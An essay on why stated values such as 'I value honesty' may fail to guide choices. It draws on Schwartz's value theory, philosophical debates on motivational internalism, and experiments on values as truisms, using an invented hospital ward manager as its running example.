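# When stated values are platitudes: why they may not motivate, and how to elicit values that guide choices

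## What value statements claim and how they can fail to guide anyone

Psychologists use the word "values" for the broad things people consider important in life, such as honesty, equality, security or family. People judge their own and others' conduct by them. Pollsters, employers, therapists and, lately, developers of artificial intelligence ask people about their values because they expect the answers to show how those people decide. An elicitation is any procedure for getting such answers. The easiest is to ask, and most people readily reply with a value statement, an explicit claim that something matters to them, such as "I value honesty" or "family comes first". But the statement may not affect what the speaker then does.

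How much someone claims by stating a value depends on what a value is. Philosophers of science have debated values a good deal in recent years, but Elliott and Korf (2024), in *Values in science*, judged the concept still ambiguous and distinguished four major concepts of value. Psychologists have come closer to agreeing on what a value is.

### What psychologists mean by a value

Much of the later work builds on the psychologist Milton Rokeach's 1973 definition of a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. According to *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), Rokeach called end states such as self-respect "terminal" values and ways of behaving such as politeness or courage "instrumental" values. He proposed that everyone holds the same 36 values, eighteen of each kind, and that people differ only in how they rank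 them. Two people can both believe that honesty is important while one gives it far more weight in decisions than the other.

Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built on Rokeach's work, and his account of values is now the most widely used. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter he wrote around 2003 for the European Social Survey, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He lists six features. Values are beliefs tied to feelings, so someone who prizes independence becomes agitated when anything threatens it. They refer to desirable goals. They hold across situations, so honesty is as relevant in sport or politics as at work. They serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. People rank them against one another. Finally, the relative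 importance of all the relevant values guides an action. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against pleasure, independence and excitement.

Schwartz derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction and what groups need to survive. The values form a circle, and the table lists them in order around it.

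| Basic value | Central goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
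| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |

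Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing personal success (achievement) fits well with seeking status (power) but badly with giving up an afternoon to help a colleague (benevolence). Schwartz reports this structure from samples in 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents in all. People can still hold opposed values, but they pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings (Schwartz, 2022).

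Schwartz's circle of values places "honest" under benevolence, together with "loyal", "helpful", "forgiving" and "responsible". The theory therefore predicts friction between honesty and power, but it gives no detail about a clash between honesty and loyalty, because both fall in the same segment. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) sets out a later version with 19 values, which divides benevolence into dependability and caring. This helps a little, but the conflicts that trouble a given person may still be too specific for either version to show.

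### Values and their neighbours

A preference shows how a person ranks options, but not what they rank them by. Two nurses may want the same rota, one because it is fair to junior staff and the other because it gives her Fridays off. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) distinguish values from preferences, goals and norms in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, which proposes a way to collect values for steering AI systems. Psychologists separate values from preferences less clearly. Rokeach defines values in terms of what is "preferable", whereas Schwartz defines them in terms of what is desirable, which allows two values to matter equally to the same person.

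Schwartz's use of the word "goal" can also be confusing. Kurt Lewin pointed out, in 1951 work that Steinert describes, that nobody reaches fairness the way they reach an ordinary goal. A value affects how a person interprets a situation, and concrete aims follow from that interpretation. For example, someone who values loyalty has to notice that loyalty is at issue, and then judge which of the available actions are loyal and which are disloyal, before they have something to aim at.

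Norms and attitudes are narrower than values because they usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. A rule that staff must report a drug error within a day is a norm, and dislike of the reporting software is an attitude. Honesty is a value, and it applies both to the report and to the conversation with the patient's family. Traits, such as impatience, differ from values in how people use them. Steinert notes that people may explain their actions by citing a trait but do not usually justify them that way. They justify them by citing values, so they have a motive to mention values whether or not those values influenced what they did.

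### Platitudes, and the case of Ruth

In all these accounts, values guide people. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, describes them as internalised structures that guide choices by evoking a sense of right and wrong and of priorities. A person who says "I value honesty" is therefore claiming that honesty guides their choices, as well as that they approve of it.

A *platitude* here is a value statement that is easy to agree with and appealing to say but does little to guide the speaker's choices. Nobody in a meeting will speak up against honesty, so a statement in favor of it is easy and appealing whoever makes it. Whether the statement guides choices depends on the speaker, which is why nobody can list platitudes in advance. "I value honesty" may be a platitude from a job applicant but not from an accountant who resigned rather than sign false accounts. Calling it a platitude does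 not imply that the applicant is lying, because they may believe it entirely.

Ruth, an invented example, manages a hospital ward. When people ask about her values, she says, "Honesty is what matters most to me." Last month a nurse on her ward skipped a second check and a patient received the wrong dose, without lasting harm. Ruth softened the incident report by writing that the check "did not take place during a period of high workload". The ward had been busy, but Ruth left out the nurse's decision to skip the check.

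Ruth makes a strong claim when her sentence is compared with Schwartz's six features. She claims that honesty is good, applies on the ward as it does elsewhere, and ranks above everything else she cares about. She also implies that this ranking shows in what she does. Any of four different faults could keep such a claim from having an effect.

### Four faults and their remedies

Ruth may have no reasons for valuing honesty. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that many values are like this, so widely shared and so rarely questioned that the people who hold them have never needed to defend them. In Opinion Science's *Values with Greg Maio*, the social psychologist Gregory Maio recalls that people fell back on their values in arguments but could rarely say why they held them. Such people have little cognitive support for their values, meaning few reasons, examples or arguments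 to call on. This need not matter when nothing tests the value, and plenty of people are reliably honest without being able to explain why honesty matters. It matters when a frightened nurse offers a good reason for leaving something out and Ruth has no argument against it. The remedy is to have the speaker work out reasons for the value and bring them to mind. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) tested this approach experimentally in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*.

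Or she has reasons, but does not know what honesty requires when she is partway through a report, such as whether she must name the nurse, or whether a true sentence that leaves out the main cause counts as honest. Maio makes the same observation about equality, which most people agree is important while disagreeing about how to achieve it or where it applies. Values are hard to apply because they are abstract, but their abstraction also makes them useful. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) credit it for the reach of values over so many different situations. The person applying them must therefore work out what they mean in each case. On Lewin's account, the failure can come even earlier, if Ruth sees the report as paperwork and doesn't think of honesty at all. The remedy is to collect value instantiations, which are concrete acts that the speaker counts as examples of the value, along with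 some near misses that she does not.

Reasons and examples don't show how much honesty matters to Ruth relative to other things, and she may never have had to find out. When she says "most", she may not be comparing honesty with anything in particular. Survey researchers have a similar problem, because some respondents rate nearly every value as highly important. Schwartz argues that researchers should measure relative importance, since trade-offs among values are what influence behaviour. One correction he offers is to subtract each person's average answer over the whole questionnaire from their score on each item. If one respondent scores an item at 6 out of 6 and averages 5.7 overall, while another scores it at 5 and averages 3.5, their corrected scores are 0.3 and 1.5. The second respondent gave the item a lower raw score but rates it much further above their own average. But the correction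 works only on the answers people give, and it cannot supply a comparison they have never made. Schwartz adds in his 2022 summary that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions until an action has conflicting implications for two of them. A person who has never had to give up anything to be honest has therefore had little occasion to learn how honesty ranks among her values. The remedy is to have the speaker choose in cases where more honesty means giving up something else she wants.

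Ruth may also have said it to look good to her superiors. Schwartz acknowledges that self-reports might largely reflect "lip-service". He replies in part with evidence from Finland and Israel, where the tendency to present oneself in a flattering light was unrelated to the tendency to rate values as important. This makes questionnaire answers more credible, but it applies less well to a manager speaking to her superiors, because she has much more to gain from her answer than someone filling in a questionnaire.

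People can also use value statements to justify their attitudes to themselves. Kristiansen and Zanna (1994), in *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*, reviewed research on Rokeach's suggestion that people appeal to shared ideas of the good to rationalise attitudes they already have. They concluded that attitudes, once formed, may well bias which values a person thinks are relevant to an issue. Schwartz found a possible example in survey data. People who agree with "giving the people more say in important government decisions" normally value independence and tolerance, but in Israel the people who most valued conformity, security and tradition endorsed it most strongly. He guesses that the government of the day was pursuing policies that conservative groups detested. If he is right, the side out of power was using the principle as an argument for its own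 cause.

When people shape their stated values to suit an audience, the remedy is to ask about something other than their values. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire does this to a limited extent. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", and mark how much each person is like them. The word "value" never comes up, but respondents can still easily tell which portraits are admirable. Klingefjord and his colleagues go further by asking what a person attends to when making a choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on AI and institutions, presents this as a way of filtering out "ideological slogans".

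A remedy for one fault can do harm when the speaker has another. If Ruth is speaking for effect, asking for her reasons will make her speech more polished, and if Kristiansen and Zanna are right, she may come to believe it. If she has never weighed honesty against anything, she may respond to a request for examples by listing occasions when honesty required no sacrifice. If she has no idea what honesty would involve, she will still give an answer when forced to choose between honesty and loyalty, but a reader will not know what she chose. An indirect question might get past her public manner and reveal a sincere value that she abandons at the first counter-argument because she has no reasons for it.

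Her statement alone cannot show which diagnosis is right, since she would use the same words in every case. The softened report still leaves several motives possible. It could reflect care for the nurse, a wish to avoid a quarrel or concern for her own reputation, all of which are among the 19 values. Skimina and colleagues discuss "value-ambivalent" behaviours, which some people perform out of values on one side of the circle and others out of values on the opposite side, so the act alone does not identify the motive.

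There may also be nothing wrong with Ruth's value. Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits, which are what matters to a person in general, from value states, which are what matters to her in one situation at one moment. A person high in benevolence doesn't always act benevolently, but she is more sensitive than others to situations that call for it. By the same reasoning, Ruth could have a strong and lasting commitment to honesty and still soften one report on a day when a colleague's distress held most of her attention. Because she said "most", her claim is easier to contradict than "I value honesty" would have been. But even then, the lapse counts against her only if she saw the report as a matter of honesty while she was writing it, and a listener can't tell that from her sentence.

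## Whether a person can sincerely hold a value and not be moved by it

Suppose Ruth did see the incident report as a matter of honesty, and means it when she says that honesty matters most to her. If she still felt no pull towards mentioning the nurse's decision, then either she is mistaken in thinking she holds the value, or she holds it but it has no motivational force, meaning no power to change what she notices, chooses or gives up. Recording "honesty" as her value would be a mistake in the first case, and in the second it would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone predict what she does. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades, mostly about moral judgements such as "it would be wrong to lie", but much of the argument also applies to value statements.

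### Internalism and externalism

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral or value judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. Externalists think the connection is contingent. They accept that most people who judge lying wrong are moved to avoid it, but think this is only because those people also have a separate desire. A person without that desire could, on this view, make the same judgement and not be motivated at all.

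Both sides accept that people ordinarily feel moved to do what they judge right, and that their motivation changes when they change their minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes. Someone who thinks she should keep a promise rather than help a stranger feels some pull to keep it, and if she decides that the stranger's need comes first, she then feels drawn to help. Neither side says how strong the pull must be, and contemporary philosophers reject the idea that it always wins. Ruth's softened report is therefore consistent with internalism, since she may have felt the pull of honesty and acted on a stronger concern for the nurse. The two sides disagree about whether she could sincerely value honesty and feel no pull at all.

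Michael Smith, in the opening paper of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), argues for internalism from the way people deliberate. They judge how desirable each option is in order to act. If someone could conclude that an option was desirable and coherently add "so what?", deliberation would never lead her to act. An externalist might propose that a desire to do whatever is desirable connects the judgement to action. But that desire would also have to be connected with deliberation, so it would need another judgement behind it, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and she could say "so what?" to that too. Smith concludes that judging an option desirable and wanting it must be linked without a further desire to connect them.

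The best externalist reply comes from Philippa Foot, and Smith sets it out at length because he thinks it exposes a gap in his argument. Etiquette required people to answer third-person letters in the third person. The rule applied even to people who did not care about it, but nobody would have called a man irrational for recognising the rule without embracing it and so being unmoved by it. The argument from deliberation shows only that people embrace the judgements they use to decide what to do. Some speakers may not use "honesty matters" that way, and may recognise it only as they would a rule of etiquette.

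Externalists say that moral judgement and motivation usually go together because most children are brought up both to believe that lying is wrong and to want to do as they should. The amoralist has the belief without the desire. Philosophers imagine him as rational and strong-willed but indifferent to his own moral judgements. If such a person is possible, internalism is false.

Smith answers that people treat moral values differently from etiquette or local attachments. Foot had pointed to the citizens of Leningrad, who defended their city through the siege. Reason did not require them to love it, and this did not trouble them. Smith agrees about Leningrad, and adds that it would be absurd for a Leningrader to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. But someone who fights for justice thinks that justice deserves the fight and that anyone who doesn't care about it is making a mistake.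 Without that belief, disapproval would be only dislike, like Smith's own dislike of people who constantly grin.

This is a claim about how people conceive of morality, as Smith says, and it does not rule out the amoralist. It does suggest asking Ruth whether she thinks a manager who sees nothing wrong with softened reports is mistaken. If she does, she treats honesty as more than a house rule or a personal taste, although her answer alone would not show that honesty moves her.

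Listless people are a harder problem for internalism than the amoralist, because they plainly exist. In a 1979 passage that Smith quotes, Stocker pointed out that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can remove the desire to pursue something good without changing the belief that it is good. Smith accepts this and claims only that someone who judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is, to that extent, irrational. Stocker had already rejected this reply, since apathy and despair are not always signs of irrationality. Smith answers that they are when they break the link between judging and wanting, just as they are when they stop people drawing inferences they could normally draw. Voerman (2011), in *On the Disconfirmation of Practical Judgements*, includes the exception in the definition, so that whoever judges that she should do something is sufficiently motivated to do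 it unless something such as a compulsion or weakness of will has impaired her self-government.

Internalism survives with these exceptions, but it becomes much less useful to a listener. The strict version would let a listener conclude from missing motivation that the speaker did not mean what she said, whereas under the weaker version Ruth may have meant it and lacked motivation only because she wrote the report at the end of a fourteen-hour shift. An interviewer who finds no sign of motivation has to ask about exhaustion and low mood before calling the statement empty, and should find out whether the motivation came back once the speaker had slept.

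An externalist interviewer would look for the desire that usually makes Ruth honest. It need not have much to do with honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the wish to be well regarded by one's neighbours, to advance one's own interests or to help the people one cares about. If Ruth tells the truth because she wants her colleagues' good opinion, her honesty should give out where they would think better of her for keeping quiet. (Experiments on moral hypocrisy look for a related pattern, people who want to appear fair without bearing the cost.)

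### Hare's inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave an internalist answer to the amoralist. He held that to sincerely judge "I ought to do X" is to accept an instruction to oneself to do X. Someone who says the words without accepting that instruction is using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people call obligatory. Hare separated three things the sentence can convey: a fact about society, that generally accepted standards require X; a fact about the speaker's psychology, that she has a feeling of obligation; and the value judgement proper. Only the value judgement commits her to acting, and Hare gave much the same account of "good".

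This can describe insincere platitudes, but it does not fit sincere ones, such as the truisms that Maio and Olson described. A job applicant who says "I value honesty" may mean little more than that honesty is something employers like to hear about. His statement is then true as a report of convention, and nobody should expect it to guide him. But someone who holds honesty as a truism is talking about honesty when she says it matters. She shares the belief with nearly everyone, but she is not just reporting that others hold it.

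An interviewer can test whether a speaker is stating her own value or only reporting other people's standards by asking her to imagine that those standards have changed. If she was only reporting them, she should withdraw her statement, just as she would correct an outdated remark about fashion. Suppose Ruth learned that every other manager in the hospital softened reports and thought it sensible. If she said that they were all wrong, she was not only reporting their standards.

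Hare's middle category is harder to exclude. A woman with a strict upbringing may feel uncomfortable about lying and call the discomfort a value. She would feel it whatever the other managers did.

Hare's inverted-commas reply to the amoralist may beg the question. The externalist David Brink objected in 1986 that the amoralist we are asked to imagine knows what is really wrong, as opposed to what people call wrong, and does not care. To insist that nobody could mean this, Hare has to assume internalism, which is the point in dispute. For the same reason, an interviewer should not assume that an indifferent speaker must be quoting other people, since she may mean what she says.

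### Believing something valuable and valuing it

Other philosophers separate believing that something is valuable from valuing it. People often believe something is valuable without valuing it, and there is nothing wrong with that. A person can think chess is a fine game, worth the devotion of those who play it, and never want to learn it.

Gary Watson's "Free Agency" (1975) separates valuing from desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want, perhaps intensely, to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet not value doing so at all. For Watson, a person's values are the ends she would say make up a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. On this account, if Ruth would still put honesty forward when calm, she values it, even though fear of a quarrel led her to soften the report. The interviewer would then need to speak to her away from her superiors,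 once she has calmed down after the incident, and ask what she would defend.

But any platitude that the speaker calmly and sincerely believes would pass this test. Watson himself came to accept, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that a person can fail to value what she judges valuable.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his paper for the 1989 symposium, David Lewis (1999) defines values roughly as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. He separates this from ordinary desire because a drug addict may crave his high and hate himself for craving it. The addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so he does not value it. (Charles Taylor has a similar idea, strong evaluation, in which people judge their own desires to be worthy or base.) Lewis counts his theory as internalist because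 it connects value with motivation by definition, but that connection affects behaviour only in people who have the desires they want to have.

Ruth can therefore value honesty, in Lewis's sense, while having little wish to write honest reports, provided she wants to have that wish. An interviewer could ask whether she would accept a painless way to stop being bothered by what she leaves out. Someone who values honesty should refuse. If Ruth would gladly accept, honesty is more like a nagging habit to her. The test's weakness is that wanting to want something is easy, and Ruth may want to care about honesty mainly because she admires people who do.

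Samuel Scheffler's account in "Valuing" (2010) is more demanding. He argues that valuing something involves believing it is valuable, being open to various emotions about how it fares, regarding those emotions as fitting, and being disposed to treat considerations that concern it as reasons for action. Someone who values a friendship, for example, worries when it is in trouble and would normally be upset by a betrayal. If Ruth values honesty in this sense, she should feel uneasy rereading her report and ashamed if the patient's family thank her for being so open. While writing it, she should also have counted the fact that it would mislead readers as a reason against it, even if she didn't act on that reason.

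Something else could outweigh honesty only if Ruth had counted honesty as a reason. If the thought that the report was misleading never had any weight with her, nothing outweighed it, and on Scheffler's account that is a sign that she values honesty weakly or not at all. It is common for one value to outweigh another. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, remarks that he values spending a night alone at home but values time with his partner more, so he won't conclude that he ought to stay in. But Ruth said that honesty matters *most* to her. If she weighed it fairly against her concern for the nurse and the concern was stronger, she can still say that she values honesty, but it is doubtful that she values it most.

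Stocker's listless person is also a problem for accounts like Scheffler's. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, imagine Barak, who has long been an attentive partner to Abby and then becomes severely depressed. He no longer works at resolving tensions, her good and bad news hardly affects him, and he lacks the energy to give her needs special weight in his decisions. Asked whether he values the relationship, he sincerely says yes. Jahn and Beck think people can reasonably disagree about whether he does, because people have two conceptions of valuing. On the "surface" account, to value something just is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak has stopped valuing his relationship. On the "layer" account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable. The dispositions are usual effects of that state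 and therefore evidence of it, but they don't constitute it, so Barak may still value the relationship.

The same choice determines whether sincere platitudes can be true. They can be on the layer account, but on the surface account they are false, because a person whose stated value does little to guide her lacks the dispositions that valuing consists in. Someone who elicits values to forecast choices has good reason to use the surface account, since she needs to know about those dispositions. Barak's therapist might prefer the layer account, which treats his commitment as something he still has and may be able to act on again.

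The surface account also explains what it means to value something *weakly*. A person may lack a whole class of dispositions, as when someone acts and deliberates in the right way but never feels anything, or may have them all but seldom have them triggered. An interviewer who wanted to know how weakly Ruth values honesty would need several past reports, some written when she was rested.

Feelings after an action are useful evidence, particularly when they are unexpected. Voerman describes a thief who judges that he has good reason to steal, expects little guilt, and is then overwhelmed by it. Voerman thinks such unexpected reactions can count against the judgement behind the act, provided the person was governing herself when she acted. Ruth may have thought that softening the report was the kind thing to do and expected to feel relieved. If she lay awake over it instead, she has some reason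 to doubt that judgement. An interviewer should therefore ask what she expected to feel as well as what she felt, because a twinge she foresaw is much weaker evidence.

It also matters what the feeling was about. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, discusses the kind of valuing that makes people who they are, and argues that its cognitive, motivational and affective components do not merely occur together. Ruth could believe in honesty but feel dreadful about the report and want to correct it only because an audit is due. Checking for each component separately would not reveal that the audit was the reason.

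### How observers decide what someone values

Applying any of these accounts means judging a person from mixed evidence, and the judge's own values can affect the result. Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder tested this by giving people short stories about characters with inner conflicts. They started from the idea that valuing is a cluster concept. Consciously believing that a thing is good, being motivated to promote it, feeling guilty for failing to, and wanting to desire it all count toward valuing it, but none is necessary or sufficient. They then proposed another criterion, that the person judging considers the thing good.

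Kauppinen, replying to an early draft of their paper, describes the two stories. In one, George grew up among racists and believes he ought to favour his own race, but he feels some pull towards treating people equally. He feels some guilt about his racism and wishes the pull would go away. In the other, George believes in equality but feels a pull towards discrimination. He feels guilty when he helps people of other races at the expense of his own, and wishes the pull would go away. The stories have the same psychological structure with the contents swapped. On average, people agreed that the first George valued racial equality despite his conscious beliefs, but did not agree that the second valued racial discrimination.

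The answers about the first George are awkward for Lewis's theory as an account of ordinary usage. This George desires *not* to desire equality, so in Lewis's sense he doesn't value it, but ordinary people say he does.

A second study gave two groups the same story. Susan had a religious upbringing, became an atheist at college, and now sees nothing wrong with premarital sex. She wants to sleep with her fiancé but feels guilty about it, and would like to be free of the guilt. Members of a Mormon Bible study group, who thought it good to refrain from premarital sex, tended to say that Susan valued refraining. People in a Manhattan park, who thought refraining was neutral, did not. Knobe and Roedder concluded that the ordinary concept of valuing has a moral component. Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist* presents evidence that moral judgements also influence intuitions about other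 people's minds and about causation.

Kauppinen accepts that people more readily credit others with values they share, but doubts that this shows anything about the concept. Interpreting someone always involves filling in what one was not told, and people do this charitably, making the person reasonable and decent by the interpreter's own standards. They see the first George as a kind of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in the runaway slave Jim but cannot bring himself to, because everything else in him responds to Jim as a person. They see the second George's guilt as a glitch with no connection to the rest of him. With these backgrounds filled in, the two Georges are no longer alike, and people's answers differ because of what they think is going on in each man's mind. Charity has its limits, and Kauppinen notes that nobody hesitates to attribute reprehensible values to Hitler.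 It can affect an interpretation most when the person is in conflict, as Ruth may well be.

Kauppinen proposed a way to check this but reported no data of his own. Researchers could ask the same respondents whether George probably has doubts about his moral beliefs, or probably feels bad when he sees a person of any race in pain. If charity explains the effect, people who say yes should be much more likely to say that George values equality. Kauppinen thought structured interviews would show more than fixed questions, because respondents may imagine quite different backgrounds.

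Whichever explanation is right, an interviewer who prizes honesty will tend to see Ruth's guilt as her true self and the softened report as a lapse. A colleague who puts loyalty to staff first may see the guilt as a leftover from a strict childhood. If Kauppinen is right, much of their disagreement is about facts each has assumed without noticing, and they can settle that part by writing down their assumptions and asking Ruth. But if Knobe and Roedder are right, the two interviewers could agree on every fact about her psychology and still disagree about whether she values honesty.

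## Evidence that people hold many values without reasons for them

Two interviewers can find out whether Ruth has reasons for valuing honesty, even if they never agree on whether she values it. They can ask for her reasons, or argue against honesty and see how she defends it. Social psychologists have tried both methods with groups of volunteers, mostly students. They took the idea from earlier experiments on more ordinary beliefs.

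### Truisms and inoculation

In the 1960s William McGuire studied cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and hardly anyone disputes. Two examples were that people should brush their teeth every day and that penicillin has benefited humankind. Gregory Maio says in his Opinion Science interview that people agreed very strongly with such statements but often could not justify them, and that a paragraph or two of opposing argument could quickly reverse their position. His example is an argument that cites a dental association as saying that brushing twice a day damages the enamel.

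Strong agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well a belief will hold up under attack. Someone with firm opinions on immigration has probably heard the objections and worked out replies, but someone who believes in brushing her teeth has never needed to defend that belief, so she has no answer to the first objection she meets. McGuire's remedy, inoculation, exposes people to a mild attack on the truism, and answering it helps them resist a stronger one later.

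Maio was not sure that values would give way so easily. People argue fiercely, and even go to war, over ideals such as freedom, but they are not passionate about penicillin. He thought they might stay attached to a value even if they could not think of a good argument for it.

### What happened when people listed their reasons

Frost explains in *The Use of Social Values* (2006) that a value is a truism if people agree with it strongly but lack cognitive support for it. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) report in *Attitudes and Values* that people in most countries agree in rating benevolence as the most important of Schwartz's ten values and power as the least. Frost mentions Rokeach's explanation for such agreement, that adults teach values in an all-or-nothing way and don't, for example, tell children to be a little bit honest.

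Cognitive support is harder to measure, because most people will write something down if an experimenter asks for reasons. Maio recalls participants replying that they had never thought about it, or that helpfulness matters because we should help others, because God says so or because their family taught them so. Some eventually added that if they helped others, others might help them, and then got confused about which came first. These answers sound improvised, but the people who gave them may still have had reasons beforehand.

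Maio and Olson therefore looked for indirect evidence. They borrowed a method from attitude research, where Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had suggested that thinking about the reasons for one's feelings can be disruptive. In the first of their three experiments, participants wrote down why self-transcendence values, the part of Schwartz's circle that includes equality and helpfulness, were important or unimportant to them. Listing reasons changed how important participants rated the values.

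Suppose a participant rates forgiveness 6 out of 7, lists her reasons for the rating, and then rates it again. If she chose 6 because of reasons she already had, listing them tells her nothing new, and she should choose something close to 6 again. If she chose it without reasons, she now has to look for some, and what she finds may change her rating. She may think of several good ones and move up to 7, or find only that her parents said so and drop to 5. A changed rating therefore suggests that the first one was not based on reasons.

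Maio and Olson's second experiment tested whether analysing reasons would unsettle any rating, however well founded. They gave only some participants cognitive support for the values before asking them all to analyse their reasons. The task changed the ratings only of those who had received no support. If the task itself unsettled ratings, it should have changed them in both groups. The hypothesis depends heavily on this comparison, because the first experiment shows only that ratings change when people think about them.

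The same effect appeared in the third experiment among people who differed in traits such as dogmatism. Ratings made after listing reasons predicted people's attitudes on related matters less well than their earlier ratings had, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust what they say and do to suit the company they are in. Thinking about reasons therefore does not always bring a rating closer to what a person cares about. High self-monitors may have written down reasons that sounded good and then adjusted their ratings to match. Ruth could do the same if she is used to choosing her words for her superiors.

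Maio and Olson's abstract reports that the ratings changed, but not by how much or in which direction. A systematic review, *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), describes the ratings as going up. The direction matters because random error is an unlikely explanation if nearly everyone's ratings rose. If some rose and others fell, the average may hardly have changed, and the finding would consist of larger shifts in both directions, which are easier to confuse with error. Listing reasons for a value also may not raise its rating. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that people in an earlier experiment behaved more fairly after listing reasons for equality, but not because equality had become more important to them.

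### Other reasons why a rating might change

People rarely give exactly the same rating twice. Suppose a participant's opinion of forgiveness stays fixed, but each of her ratings includes a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. Her two ratings will then differ by about 0.56 points on average. A change in ratings therefore counts as an effect of listing reasons only to the extent that it exceeds the change in a comparison group. Maio and Olson's second experiment provides such a comparison, because the participants who received support should have made random errors too. Their errors might have been smaller, though, if the material suggested the same answer to everybody.

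A more serious problem is that people may not recall all their reasons. A participant may have a dozen reasons for valuing honesty but recall only the two easiest to put into words. If she adjusts her rating to fit those two, it will change even though she had many more reasons all along. The second experiment cannot rule this out, because people who have just read good reasons will have them fresh in mind, and their ratings should stay steady whether those reasons were new to them or reminders of ones they already had.

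A better test would compare people who already differ in how much they have thought about a value, such as campaigners who argue for equality every week and people who simply agree with it. If Maio and Olson are right, listing reasons should barely change the campaigners' ratings. Ruth can't use a reason she doesn't recall, so while a frightened nurse is pleading with her, it hardly matters whether she has reasons she can't recall or none at all. The difference matters more for the remedy, because she may need only a reminder, or she may have to work out her reasons from the beginning.

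Putting an opinion into words can also help to create it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people for their views on political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only half of the changes. The experimenters asked one group just to confirm the altered answers and another to also argue for them. Both groups' attitudes shifted, but considerably more among those who had given arguments. The experimenters measured attitudes again a week later and described the shifts as lasting. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result.

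People often hear arguments about prominent political issues like these, so someone whose opinion shifted after explaining it may still have had reasons for it before. The parallel with values is loose, because Strandberg and his colleagues misled people about what they had said, whereas Maio and Olson asked about values that participants had actually rated, and invited reasons for and against them.

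It is also unclear which rating an interviewer should trust. Bortolotti's *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* contrasts the view of philosophers such as Richard Moran, that people can gain authority over their own attitudes by deliberating about their reasons, with psychological evidence. That evidence suggests that people who deliberate in this way report attitudes that fit neither what they said earlier nor what they do later. If Moran is right, a participant who lowers her rating after thinking about it may be making up her mind for the first time, so the new rating could be more truly hers even if it predicts her behaviour less accurately than the old one.

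### Attacks on equality

Experimenters can also test a value by arguing against it, as McGuire did with toothbrushing. Maio wrote a couple of pages against equality, citing disputes of the time about hiring and quotas. He doubted they would have much effect, but participants who read them rated equality much lower than a control group did. Maio could not remember the exact figures in the interview, but thought the ratings had moved by about 30 to 50 per cent.

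Some of this movement may have come from readers changing what they took "equality" to mean. Someone who thought of equal pay beforehand and hiring quotas afterwards could rate the word lower and still care just as much about equal pay.

Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, tested whether inoculation would protect people's support for equality. In their first experiment, some participants wrote reasons in favour of equality, while others worked on the arguments against it. Everyone then read an essay attacking equality, which persuaded both groups less than it persuaded people who had prepared no defence. In the second experiment, some participants only read a list of reasons for and against equality (twenty reasons, according to Russo and colleagues). Reading the list also helped, but people who had both read it and done the active exercise resisted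 the attack best.

Russo and her colleagues report an effect of active defence of 0.57 standard deviations in both experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 72 per cent of the people who had prepared a defence would rate equality higher than the average person who had not. The effect is sizeable, but the two groups still overlap a great deal.

The commitment people feel after writing in support of a value could explain only part of the exercise's effect, because working on the arguments against equality also protected that value, and so did reading. Bernard and his colleagues found that the defences led participants to argue back more against the essay. Participants who argued back more also rated equality higher afterwards and had more favourable attitudes on related issues, as we would expect if people had lacked arguments and used them once they had some. This link is weaker evidence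 than the main result, because the experimenters did not control how much each person argued back, and something else, such as interest in the subject, could have affected both the arguing and the ratings.

In a 2012 study by an independent team, Blankenship and colleagues, some participants read an attack on equality and others read an attack on affirmative action, a policy that many people support in the name of equality. Hanel and colleagues report that attitudes towards affirmative action changed more after the attack on equality than after the direct attack. People who have argued about the policy before may have replies ready, while few have ever had to defend equality itself. Hanel and colleagues also point out that a direct attack can make its purpose too obvious, which puts people who don't want to change their minds on their guard. In that case, participants may have had as few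 arguments for the policy as for equality, but been more determined to keep their opinion of the policy.

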